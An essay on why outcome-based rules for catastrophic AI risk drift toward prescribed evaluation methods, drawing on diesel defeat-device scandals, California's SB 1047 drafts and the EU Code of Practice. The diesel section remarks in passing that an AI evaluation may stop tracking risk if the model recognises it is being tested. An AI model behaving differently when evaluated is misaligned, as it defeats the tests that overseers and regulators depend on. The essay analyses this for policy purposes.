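# Why outcome-based AI safety rules drift into de facto method prescriptions

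## Outcome duties, and why catastrophic AI risk is hard to measure

Some AI safety laws and official guidance cover only the most capable general-purpose models and the worst harms they could contribute to, such as the deliberate release of a pathogen or a cyberattack that takes down a power grid. For these harms, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have often written or proposed rules that require developers to keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low but let them choose how.

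A rule like that creates an outcome duty, a legal duty to achieve a result that doesn't specify how. A method rule instead specifies the steps, tests or controls that a firm must use. A developer under an outcome duty can in principle choose its own methods, but it eventually has to satisfy a regulator, an auditor or a court that the risk is low, and they need evidence to examine. An agency publishes non-binding guidance on how to meet the duty, describing evidence it would accept. Somebody turns the guidance into a template, and after a few years a developer that offers any other kind of evidence risks having it rejected. Drift here means the process by which firms come to meet an outcome duty, in practice, only by particular methods.

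### Three kinds of rule

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese mostly refers to outcome duties as performance-based regulation. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work they regulate. Method rules, which the paper calls technology-based regulation, apply while the firm is acting, for example by requiring it to fit a particular filter or heat a product to a set temperature. Outcome duties apply only to the output. Management-based regulation applies to planning. The firm must study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and document what it does, but within some general headings it decides what the plan contains.

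American meat and poultry plants have worked this way since the Department of Agriculture issued rules on hazard analysis in 1996. A plant draws a flow chart of its process, finds the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard, sets its own limit for each point, decides how often to check, and keeps records. Inspectors may read the plan and the records and take their own samples. The plant doesn't need advance approval, though the agency can later find the plan inadequate.

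Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice between the three types depends mainly on how cheaply government can measure the result and how similar firms are, both to each other and over time. An outcome duty works when measurement is cheap, and a method rule works when firms are alike and their technology is stable, because one good method will suit them all. If neither condition holds, they see a strong theoretical case for requiring firms to plan.

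Frontier AI looks like a case where neither holds. Its technology changes quickly, which weakens the case for a method rule even though the developers are few and fairly similar. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports a notable lack of stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of these models, and attributes it to the speed of technical change. The theory therefore favours planning rules, and several AI rules do require a safety framework, the developer's own document on how it assesses and limits severe risks.

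But planning rules are vague too. Coglianese and Lazer mention "ambiguity over what constitutes 'good management'", and they note that food regulators published nonbinding guides with sample hazards and responses. The regulations left plants a great deal of latitude, but small plants that relied on the guides probably used less of it.

Real rules also mix the types, and outcome duties vary in how precisely they define the result. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002), a report on a workshop of American regulators and academics, gives the example of plants growing beside railway track. One rule might require the railway to stop them becoming a fire hazard, and another to keep them at least three feet from the rails. Both state a result, but an inspector can enforce the three-foot rule with a tape measure. A duty to keep catastrophic risk "acceptable" is much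 closer to the fire-hazard rule. According to the workshop's participants, officials who are used to checklists dislike the discretion that loose duties give them, and firms dislike officials having it. Both therefore have a reason to ask for more detail, especially small firms that would rather be told what to do than pay to find out.

### Control and proof

A method of control is what a developer does to reduce a risk, such as filtering a model's outputs or removing dangerous material from its training data. A method of proof is what the developer does to show that the risk is low. A rule can leave the method of control entirely open and still prescribe the method of proof.

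Coglianese and colleagues had already noticed this in nuclear safety. A rule may require only a certain level of safety at a power plant, yet oblige the operator to demonstrate that level with a highly specified modelling method, perhaps a computer simulation that the regulator must approve. The participants thought this could bring back many of the shortcomings of prescription.

Most AI evaluations are methods of proof. A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or causes. Running one doesn't itself make the model safer, though the result may lead the developer to add a control. So even when a rule on AI comes to expect particular evaluations, its defenders can still truthfully say that developers choose their own safety measures.

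That defence is weaker than it sounds, because firms design products to pass the test. When American carmakers first fitted air bags under a performance standard, the required crash test used dummies the size of an average adult man. The air bags passed without any cheating, but they caused numerous deaths among children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents until regulators required dummies of several sizes (Coglianese, *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, The Regulatory Review, 2015). Although the rule left air bag design open, the choice of dummy largely determined it.

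### The arithmetic of rare events

The most convincing evidence that a risk is low would be a long record without accidents. Coglianese (2017) argues in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that outcome duties do badly when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. Simple arithmetic shows how far regulators are from being able to measure the risk of a catastrophe.

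Suppose that every AI model in use has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in any given year, independently of the others, and count one model in use for one year as a model-year. The probability of getting through *n* model-years with no catastrophe is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A clean record is compatible with many values of *p*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

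(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

To show that a model's yearly probability of causing a catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000, a regulator would need about 3,000 model-years without one. That would take 300 years with ten models in wide use, or 30 years with a hundred. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would take ten times as long.

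Even if the true probability were 1 in 100 per model per year, ten times the limit, a group of ten models would still get through a year without incident about 90% of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). An official would therefore learn almost nothing from a clean year about whether the models met the limit.

The assumptions are also generous. One is that old and new models are equally dangerous, but the worry is that newer models can do more, so one generation's record is poor evidence about the next. Another is that somebody would notice each catastrophe and trace it to the model.

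Engineers in other fields have the same difficulty. They model how a failure could happen and estimate each part, a technique called probabilistic risk assessment. At the 2002 workshop, some participants warned that it needs large amounts of data, while others thought it most valuable when data are few, since the agency has to decide anyway. One participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", meaning that a firm can arrange its model and data to make its own plan look good without anybody lying. Regulators also watch for early signs, such as unplanned shutdowns at a nuclear plant. These are not dangerous in themselves, but frequent shutdowns may mean the plant is having problems.

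A count of shutdowns is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a risk that nobody can measure directly. Every workable method of proof for catastrophic AI risk uses proxies, so its reliability depends largely on how well they track that risk.

### A proxy under good conditions

One fear is that AI models could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. A quick proxy for this risk is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions used to score a model. Leading models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. These results are worrying, but answering questions about an experiment is different from helping a beginner carry it out. To measure that help, researchers run uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous or related task with and without an AI model.

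*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what was then the largest and longest such trial in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work out how to do five tasks that together model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only training was safety instruction and a four-hour introduction to using AI. Of the participants, 76 were randomly assigned to use the ordinary internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that would normally screen for dangerous content. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

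The study's preregistered main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group had somewhat higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, most notably growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures even when they did not finish.

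So few people completed the harder tasks that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The team therefore pooled all five tasks in a post hoc statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These results are consistent with AI slightly hindering beginners or more than doubling their chances of success.

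This careful trial shows that a very large effect is unlikely for those models and those beginners, and Hong and colleagues reasonably offer the upper bound as a check on policy debates that had relied mostly on theory. But the trial falls short as proof that a developer has met an outcome duty. The models date from mid-2025, and the vendors released two new ones during the trial. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues warn against reading the result as an estimate of worst-case risk. Even if the effect were known to be exactly 1.4, estimating the risk would require multiplying it by quantities nobody knows, such as how many people would try and how often they would succeed without help.

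The two proxies also support different conclusions, since the benchmarks suggest a serious danger and the trial's main result suggests a slight one. The choice of proxy therefore largely determines whether the developer is judged to have done its duty. If Ziosi and colleagues are right about the lack of consensus, officials have no agreed science on which to base that choice.

### From duty to expected method

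With that in place it is possible to say how drift works. It has four steps.

1. Duty. The law requires a result that nobody can observe directly.
2. Proxy. A developer, an agency or a standards body picks something measurable to stand in for the result.
3. Evidence an official can check. Officials have limited time and have to treat firms alike, so they ask for the proxy in a form they can compare and file: a score, a completed template, an auditor's signature.
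4. Expected method. Firms notice which evidence goes through without questions and produce that. The text of the law is the same as before, but anyone who does something else now has some explaining to do.

This drift can happen without anyone intending it, and much of it is helpful, since officials get consistency and firms get some certainty. Coglianese and colleagues describe the same drift in older fields, where trade associations, standards organisations and governments wrote codes of practice for firms that could not work out compliance alone. The codes were not binding, but they usually took the form of the prescriptions that the outcome duty was meant to replace.

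One remedy from those fields is the equivalence clause, which accepts another method if the firm shows that it achieves the same objective. This works well when the firm and the regulator can both measure the objective. When the objective is avoiding a rare catastrophe, the firm has to show equivalence on a proxy, which already favors the expected method. Another idea is to accept that principles will turn into rules and to manage the change in stages.

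Critics worry most about lock-in, where rules, contracts or habits keep a method in use after better ones exist. Coglianese and Lazer describe how this happens with methods of control. A firm that has to buy a particular pollution filter comes to rely on it and loses interest in changing its process to produce less pollution in the first place. The clearest long record of lock-in for methods of proof comes from diesel engines.

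### Diesel engines and the test cycle

Diesel is an easier case than AI in one important way, because the outcome was always measurable. American law limits the nitrogen oxides (NOx, gases that help form smog) that an engine may emit, and anybody with the right instrument can measure them in the exhaust.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checked truck engines with a twenty-minute laboratory test. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Judge Approves Emissions Settlement*, the test imitated stop-and-go city driving. An engine that passed could be certified for sale. By the 1990s, electronic controls let manufacturers tune an engine separately for different conditions. They made engines run clean under test conditions and fuel-efficient on the motorway, where trucks spend much of their time. Emissions there rose to as much as three times the limit.

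This case has all four steps. The duty was to limit pollution, the proxy was pollution during a particular twenty-minute test, the checkable evidence was a pass, and the expected method was an engine calibrated to the test cycle.

In October 1998, seven diesel engine manufacturers that together held 95% of the American market agreed to spend more than $1 billion to settle the government's charges. This included a civil penalty of $83.4 million, then the largest in environmental enforcement. In *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998), the Department of Justice counted 1.3 million affected engines and estimated their excess emissions that year alone at more than 1.3 million tons of NOx, as much as an additional 65 million cars would produce. Coglianese and Nash write in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, a summary of their longer study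 *The Law of the Test*, that the excess emissions may have contributed to more than 4,100 premature deaths.

The manufacturers denied having done anything illegal and claimed in Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'* that the agency had known what they were doing. A columnist at Heavy Duty Trucking wrote that engine makers believed their only legal obligation was to meet the limit on the test cycle, and cited an unnamed source who said one of them had a letter from EPA confirming this. The Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly argued that the engines were accused of defeating a standard they met exactly on the agency's own test. In a notice of one settlement in the Federal Register (1998), the government said that the makers had not adequately disclosed their computer strategies and that the strategies were illegal "defeat devices".

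The parties disagreed about whether the duty was to meet the limit or to pass the test. On the first reading, the makers had broken the law daily on the motorways, and on the second they had complied. The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided between the two readings. The industry held the second reading, some of it apparently in good faith, which shows how completely a test can replace the result it measures.

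American car rules already banned defeat devices to prevent gaming, as the clean transport research group ICCT (2016) explains. The definition starts from any component that senses speed, temperature, gear or another parameter in order to change how the emission controls work. But such components also have legitimate uses, such as protecting an engine under abnormal conditions. Regulators need judgement and a good deal of information from the manufacturer to tell legitimate uses from cheating.

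Volkswagen's case, some fifteen years later, was more clear-cut. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in its 2.0-litre diesel cars of model years 2009 to 2015 turned the full emission controls on only during a test. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. The company pleaded guilty to three felonies. In *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the Department of Justice counted about 590,000 cars sold in the United States. EPA puts a separate settlement at $14.7 billion. Coglianese and Nash see the same tactics in both scandals, but Volkswagen lied to its regulator for nearly seven years, which is fraud under any kind of rule. Drift usually looks like the truck makers' case, in which the companies, by their own account, did what the system seemed to require of them.

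Volkswagen was caught because its cars' actual emissions could be measured on the road. EPA had not applied the lesson of 1998 to passenger cars, which it tested on rollers in a laboratory while keeping its road tests for heavy trucks. A small non-profit paid a university researcher to drive two Volkswagens on ordinary roads with instruments attached, and two cars were enough. Nobody can directly measure a model's probability of catastrophe. If an AI evaluation stops tracking the risk, whether because developers aim at it or because the model recognises that it is being tested, the mismatch could last much longer.

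Regulators responded to the diesel scandals mostly by adding tests. The 1998 settlements required the makers to pass tests beyond the federal procedure, to catch any new defeat devices. In-use limits followed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Truck Loopholes 101* describes a rule under which an engine on the road may not exceed 1.5 times its certified emissions level. The federal test procedure still did not cover long idling or light loads, when a truck's catalyst can cool below the roughly 200°C it needs and emissions climb steeply. The group expected EPA to add a test cycle for those conditions, as state regulators already had.

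After Volkswagen, EPA also tried "special testing", which uses random variations on the standard cycles or entirely new ones, according to the agency's inspector general, quoted in the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor. It found defeat devices at one or more other manufacturers. A test that changes without notice is harder to design for, but it also means firms can no longer know in advance exactly what will satisfy the agency. That certainty was a large part of why they liked a fixed cycle.

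The federal test procedure stayed in place throughout, with new cycles and limits added around it. Whether that counts as lock-in is debatable. On-road instruments had become available that catch emissions a laboratory cycle misses. But a repeatable laboratory test lets an agency compare engines fairly, and it is hard to see how certification could work without one. The surrounding rules are still changing. In July 2026, EPA proposed amending its standards for truck engines of model year 2027 and later, and eight environmental groups opposed the proposal in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties* (2026).

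## California's SB 1047: a duty of reasonable care and the guidance that would have filled it

Unlike the diesel rules, which named a test from the start, California's Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risk from AI, never named one. Between February and August of that year, its drafters kept changing how closely developers would have to follow guidance that nobody had yet written.

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February. It applied mainly to AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model acting on its own in ways that would be crimes if a human committed them.

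### The February version

As Wiener introduced it, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". The developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. A developer that couldn't exclude this could still go ahead unless an unreasonable risk remained, but it had to be able to shut the model down, write a safety and security protocol (the bill's name for a safety framework), certify its compliance every year and "implement all covered guidance".

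Covered guidance included guidance from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and from a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. It also extended to the standards of standard-setting organisations, practices that experts in universities and nonprofits generally recognised, and industry best practices, such as the testing procedures of developers of comparable models. If the leading labs adopted a new evaluation, the others might have had to run it too. Another clause made a safety determination unreasonable if it overlooked a weakness in testing that a comparable developer had already found.

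The Division would also have accredited private bodies to certify that developers followed its standards, and drafted model jury instructions that took into account how a developer's protocol compared with those of its competitors. A developer could determine that a new model qualified if it scored lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that had already qualified. The bill went further than drift because its text made guidance an obligation from the first day, before most of that guidance existed.

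### From excluding danger to reasonable care

The drafters then loosened both the standard and the link to guidance.

| Text | What the developer had to show | What it had to do with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | It can "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, or else it takes on the further duties | Implement all of it |
| April 2024 | The same, but as an optional exemption | Implement all of it, from fewer sources |
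| July 2024 | Its tests give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Consider it |
| August 2024, as passed | It took "reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk | Consider it |

The April text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) removed the standard-setting organisations and the academic and nonprofit experts from the list but kept rivals' testing procedures. An Assembly committee later proposed dropping the exemption.

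In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explained the last change for the bill's supporters. He wrote that models can behave in unexpected ways and that nobody can foresee every harm, so the drafters chose the most common standard in existing tort law, the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. The same amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division and let developers record their specific tests before release instead of fixing them before training, because testing is often iterative.

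However, the Division's power to write guidance survived in the enrolled bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which moved it to the state's Government Operations Agency. The bill required the agency to issue yearly guidance from January 2027 that included "more specific components of, or requirements under" the developer's duties. Developers had to consider this guidance along with industry best practices and guidance from NIST and the federal AI Safety Institute. This was a weak duty, since a developer could read the guidance, disagree and do something else.

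Two other provisions would have discouraged developers from departing from the guidance. From 2026 each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the main section of the bill, which included the duty of care and the duty to consider guidance. The agency would have written binding rules for these auditors, and the rules had to be consistent with the federal guidance. In a lawsuit, the court would have weighed the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how rigorously it investigated its risks, and how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. The bill called these factors "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer that used an unusual evaluation could still have won its case.

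A developer would probably have preferred to avoid a court case over whether it had taken reasonable care. An auditor signing a report on "reasonable care" would have needed something to compare the developer with, and the agency's guidance would have been the obvious choice. The developer would have had to publish the report, with redactions, and send it to the Attorney General. If it had run the tests in the guidance, it would have had less to explain each year.

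That last step is a prediction that nobody can check, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, after the legislature had passed it on 28 and 29 August. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) reported that he had raised concerns about which models it covered. The scope was a weak point. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, call the computing threshold a rough proxy for the next generation of models. They argue that it would almost certainly have missed o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. The successive texts of the bill show how the drafters tied the duty to guidance, but what the guidance would have contained, and how strictly auditors would have read it, is still open to argument.

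### Anthropic's alternative

Many of the August changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to press reports cited in IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) objected that the state could sue a developer for large penalties before any harm had occurred, under standards that officials had yet to write. It argued that best practices in AI safety were still a subject of original research and that officials might be wrong about what works. It said its leaders had spent months drafting its safety framework, and the first product launch under it still uncovered many ambiguities. The company called such policies "wet clay" and argued that prescribing too much too early risked locking the industry into poor practices.

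Anthropic proposed requiring developers to publish a protocol but letting them decide its contents. Before any harm, the state would step in only if a developer failed to publish or follow a protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, the developer would share liability if its protocol fell short of "best practices or relevant standards" and this materially contributed to the harm, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic called this approach deterrence and expected the threat of liability to encourage developers to do whatever actually prevents catastrophes. It noted that people who doubt the risk could ignore it at their own peril.

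In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, after the amendments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). One remaining worry was close to the drift from outcome-based rules to prescribed methods. The agency's guidance was not binding, but the agency also shaped the mandatory audits, in which auditors had to assess a duty as open-ended as reasonable care. Anthropic found the wording ambiguous but thought it would probably not cause unnecessary enforcement. It also accepted that prescriptive rules might suit the industry once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two to three years. As one of the few firms the bill would have regulated, Anthropic had an obvious interest in light enforcement. It later endorsed SB 53, California's 2025 successor bill.

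The supporters' answer, in Calvin's overview, is that the amendments limited civil penalties to violations that cause harm or an imminent threat. That met much of the July complaint, but the supporters kept safety guidance and the rules for auditors in the bill, which Calvin counted among the Division's most important responsibilities.

*Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replied more directly. The writer, who was undecided about the bill, objected that the July proposal would remove the main means of preventing a catastrophe, and that some harms are hard to remedy afterwards. The writer also doubted the point about lock-in and saw no clear reason why publishing precise tests would make the industry settle on bad ones sooner than publishing vague ones. Someone would still have to judge the quality of a protocol. If that fell to the courts, they would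 be harder for the industry to capture than an agency but would lack technical experts.

Under the July proposal, a company would not owe damages simply because a catastrophe had occurred. It would owe them if its protocol was worse than "best practices or relevant standards", so a court would have to judge the company's methods. Anthropic expected best practices to emerge as companies experimented. Once they had, a cautious developer would have good reason to copy them.

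### What a court would look to

Negligence law generally works this way. A court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it often looks at what others in the trade do to decide. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues on this basis that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in the United States. Its main example is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which developers may apply as best suits them. A companion document suggests that developers plan how to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. The paper concludes that a developer without such a plan breaches its duty of care and would be liable for damage that follows, and that many AI companies appear to be in breach already.

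Their argument relies on a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Most tugs at the time had none either, but the court still found a breach because common practice did not excuse omitting a reasonable precaution that cost little compared with the lost cargo.

In The T.J. Hooper, a court held tug owners liable for not having working radios, even though carrying them was not standard practice. The case limits drift in one way, since a developer that runs the same evaluations as everybody else could still lose in court. But it also shows how courts end up prescribing methods, because after such a ruling any sensible owner would equip a tug with a radio.

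The reasoning in the tugboat case is also much harder to apply to AI. Put roughly, a precaution is worth taking if

*B* < Δ*p* × *L*

where *B* is its cost, Δ*p* is how much it lowers the probability of the harm, and *L* is the size of the loss. Take *L* as $500 million, the bill's threshold for a cyberattack, and suppose an extra evaluation costs $1 million. It is worth running if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points. Storms sink cargo often enough for a court to guess at Δ*p* for a radio. For an event that has never happened, neither side can show whether an evaluation makes a difference of 0.2 points or none. A judge who can't do the sum is likely to fall back on published standards and on what other developers did.

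Whether those standards already bind anyone is disputed. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open whether SB 1047 would have created new duties of care or only codified existing ones. If no such duty exists yet, a voluntary standard has little legal effect when a stranger misuses a model. In its July letter, Anthropic agreed that courts rightly would not blame a laptop's manufacturer if a terrorist used the laptop to plan an attack. It argued that AI differs because developers can train a model to refuse, but it wanted the statute to make this clear, which suggests that it did not think existing law settled the point. NIST's documents are also a weak basis for a legal standard, since Kierans and colleagues concede that the documents give frontier developers no clear template for governance and reporting. The role of custom and standards in American negligence cases is well documented, but applying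 them to a frontier model is an argument by analogy.

A negligence standard should lock in methods less than a written rule does, because a court can decide that last year's usual evaluation was no longer reasonable. But courts can do this only when someone sues over a harm, and catastrophes are rare, so in the meantime developers have to guess what counts as reasonable.

### Strict liability and the insurers

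Under strict liability, the developer pays for the damage its model causes however careful it was, so a court has to settle only causation and the amount. Of the options here, this comes closest to a pure outcome duty, because nobody has to decide what counts as a good evaluation.

Liability gives a developer less incentive to take care when the damage exceeds what the developer can pay. A commenter under the LessWrong post gave the example of a developer worth $5 billion whose model contributes to a $400 billion catastrophe. If the yearly probability is 1 in 1,000, the expected damage is $400 million a year, but the developer can lose at most $5 billion, so its expected loss is only $5 million a year. A precaution that removed the risk for $50 million a year would save society far more than it cost, but it would cost the developer more than it saved. A richer developer would have a stronger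 incentive, but much of its value might disappear in the same disaster.

The commenter proposed penalising developers for creating the risk, as regulators penalise nuclear plants for unsafe practices even when no accident follows. But someone would have to define an unsafe practice, so the regulator would again be judging methods before any harm occurred.

Another commenter suggested compulsory insurance, provided insurers price the risk accurately and early catastrophes are small enough for them to survive. Accurate pricing is the harder condition to meet, because insurers normally work from past claims and have almost none for catastrophic AI risk. They would need other evidence from the developer, most likely the same kinds of scores, audit reports and questionnaires that officials ask for.

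In nuclear power, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped American operators' liability for radiological accidents at the most insurance they could get, so others bear any losses above the cap. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Decker and Rauhut, who found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators on their governance practices as well as on whether they meet the regulator's minimum. Documenting those practices well could reduce an operator's liability and make insurance and finance easier to get, and Decker and Rauhut responded with a governance template. Kierans and colleagues want something similar for AI, with detailed templates in NIST's framework and certification that would cap a developer's liability. They also warn repeatedly against superficial compliance, which a template can easily encourage.

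The claim that insurers would prescribe methods for frontier AI is still an inference from cases like this one. Insurers might at least drop a bad method sooner than legislators would, since they can change their questions at each renewal and a competitor can accept different evidence. But insurers learn which questions matter mainly from claims, and the first claim might not come for decades.

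## The EU Code of Practice: from a duty to mitigate risk to named evaluations

SB 1047 would have left the choice of evaluations to later guidance. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, already prescribes part of the method. Its Article 55 covers developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the few most advanced models, whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or public security.

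The article requires these developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the European Commission's supervisor for such models), protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and evaluate the model. The evaluation duty has the most specific wording. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, the evaluation must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and include documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave harmfully.

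The duty to mitigate is a loose outcome duty, since Article 55 doesn't set an acceptable level of remaining risk. The duty to evaluate prescribes a method of proof, so a developer that found another way to show its model was harmless would still have to run a model evaluation.

The statute doesn't specify which evaluations count, and its two criteria, that protocols be standardised and that they reflect the state of the art, are hard to meet together. A protocol usually becomes standard only after many people have used it for a while, and in AI the best available method may have changed by then. Article 56 leaves the details to codes of practice, which the AI Office must encourage and help to draw up. EPRS (2025), from the European Parliament's research service, describes the code for general-purpose models as a non-binding guide to technical compliance and notes that developers may meet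 their obligations by different technical means.

### What the Act gives to standards and what it gives to the Code

One of the three ways a developer can show that it complies with Article 55 is to follow a harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. This brings a presumption of conformity, meaning that the developer is legally assumed to comply, as far as the standard covers the duty, unless the AI Office shows otherwise.

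Until a harmonised standard is available, a developer may "rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but following a code doesn't create a presumption of conformity under Article 55. A developer that follows neither a standard nor a code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

Following the Code does not give a provider a presumption of conformity, because Article 55 of the EU AI Act grants that presumption only for compliance with standards. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) does not claim one. It describes the Code as a guide for demonstrating compliance and adds that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of it. That caveat alone would not rule out a rebuttable presumption, which isn't conclusive evidence either.

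Lawyers and officials disagree about how much protection this leaves. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, concluded that the Code "does not provide legal certainty". The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and "more legal certainty than if they proved compliance through other methods". Both can be right, since the Commission is comparing the Code with a developer building its own case from nothing. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates the Commission's opinion to 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply.

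The original Article 56, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, let the Commission approve a code of practice and give it "general validity within the Union", which would have extended the Code beyond the firms that had signed it. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph and removed the power. The Commission now only has to assess whether a code covers the duties, monitor how well it works and publish its view.

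That closed the most direct legal route from voluntary guidance to binding rule. The practical incentive to sign remains, and it has grown since the AI Office became able to enforce these duties in August 2026. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by alternative adequate means. A developer that signs can organise its evidence under the Code's headings, and an official can check it against them, while one that doesn't sign has to persuade the Commission that its own headings are the right ones.

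### How the drafts changed

The AI Office chose 13 independent experts to write the Code. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) reports 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, after the Act's deadline of 2 May.

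Under Article 56, codes were to include key performance indicators "as appropriate", and participants were to report their results against them. An indicator for evaluations might have been the share of tests that an outside team had repeated. The third draft, published in March 2025, dropped key performance indicators. Oliver and colleagues told readers not to expect any in the final version either, and wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead.

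This removed a kind of target that firms could have optimized for, as engine makers did with the test cycle. But officials still needed something to check, so a longer list of things to report replaced it. A reporting duty can shape developers' work because they will prefer evaluations that produce the items on the list, even though the duty looks less prescriptive than a numerical target because it doesn't state what the result should be.

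The drafters knew about the danger of proxies. They wanted measures specific enough for developers to understand how to meet them, but also robust against circumvention, partly by "avoiding unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics". To keep the Code current, they planned to refer to sources that change over time, such as incident databases and consensus standards. Being specific conflicts with avoiding proxies when the outcome is a rare catastrophe, because without a proxy there is little to be specific about. The final chapter often uses terms such as "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art" instead.

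The drafters also softened their support for alternative methods. In the third draft, they wrote that if developers could demonstrate equal or better safety outcomes by less burdensome approaches, "we should support their wider adoption". The final text moves this idea into recital (f), one of the introductory statements that guide interpretation, and describes such methods as "meriting consideration for wider adoption". Over the same months, the number of commitments for the most advanced models fell from 16 to 10.

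Developers objected that the Code required too much. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and it is not on the Commission's list of signatories. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the Act. The text gives some support to the second complaint. For instance, Article 55 of the Act does not mention outside evaluators, but the Code requires them in most cases. The Code's defenders can reply that Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation, and that a developer evaluating its own model does not meet that standard.

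Civil society groups had the opposite complaint, that the third draft made it optional to assess many risks to fundamental rights. The final chapter partly addresses this. Signatories must assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, including those to fundamental rights, signatories must list and analyse candidates but decide for themselves which ones are systemic.

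### How tightly the chapter fixes methods

The safety and security chapter consists of commitments, more detailed measures under each, and appendices. Its provisions range from lists of examples to exact quantities.

| How tight | Provision | What the developer can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Evaluation methods (Measure 3.2), safety mitigations (Measure 5.1) | The method, if it is appropriate |
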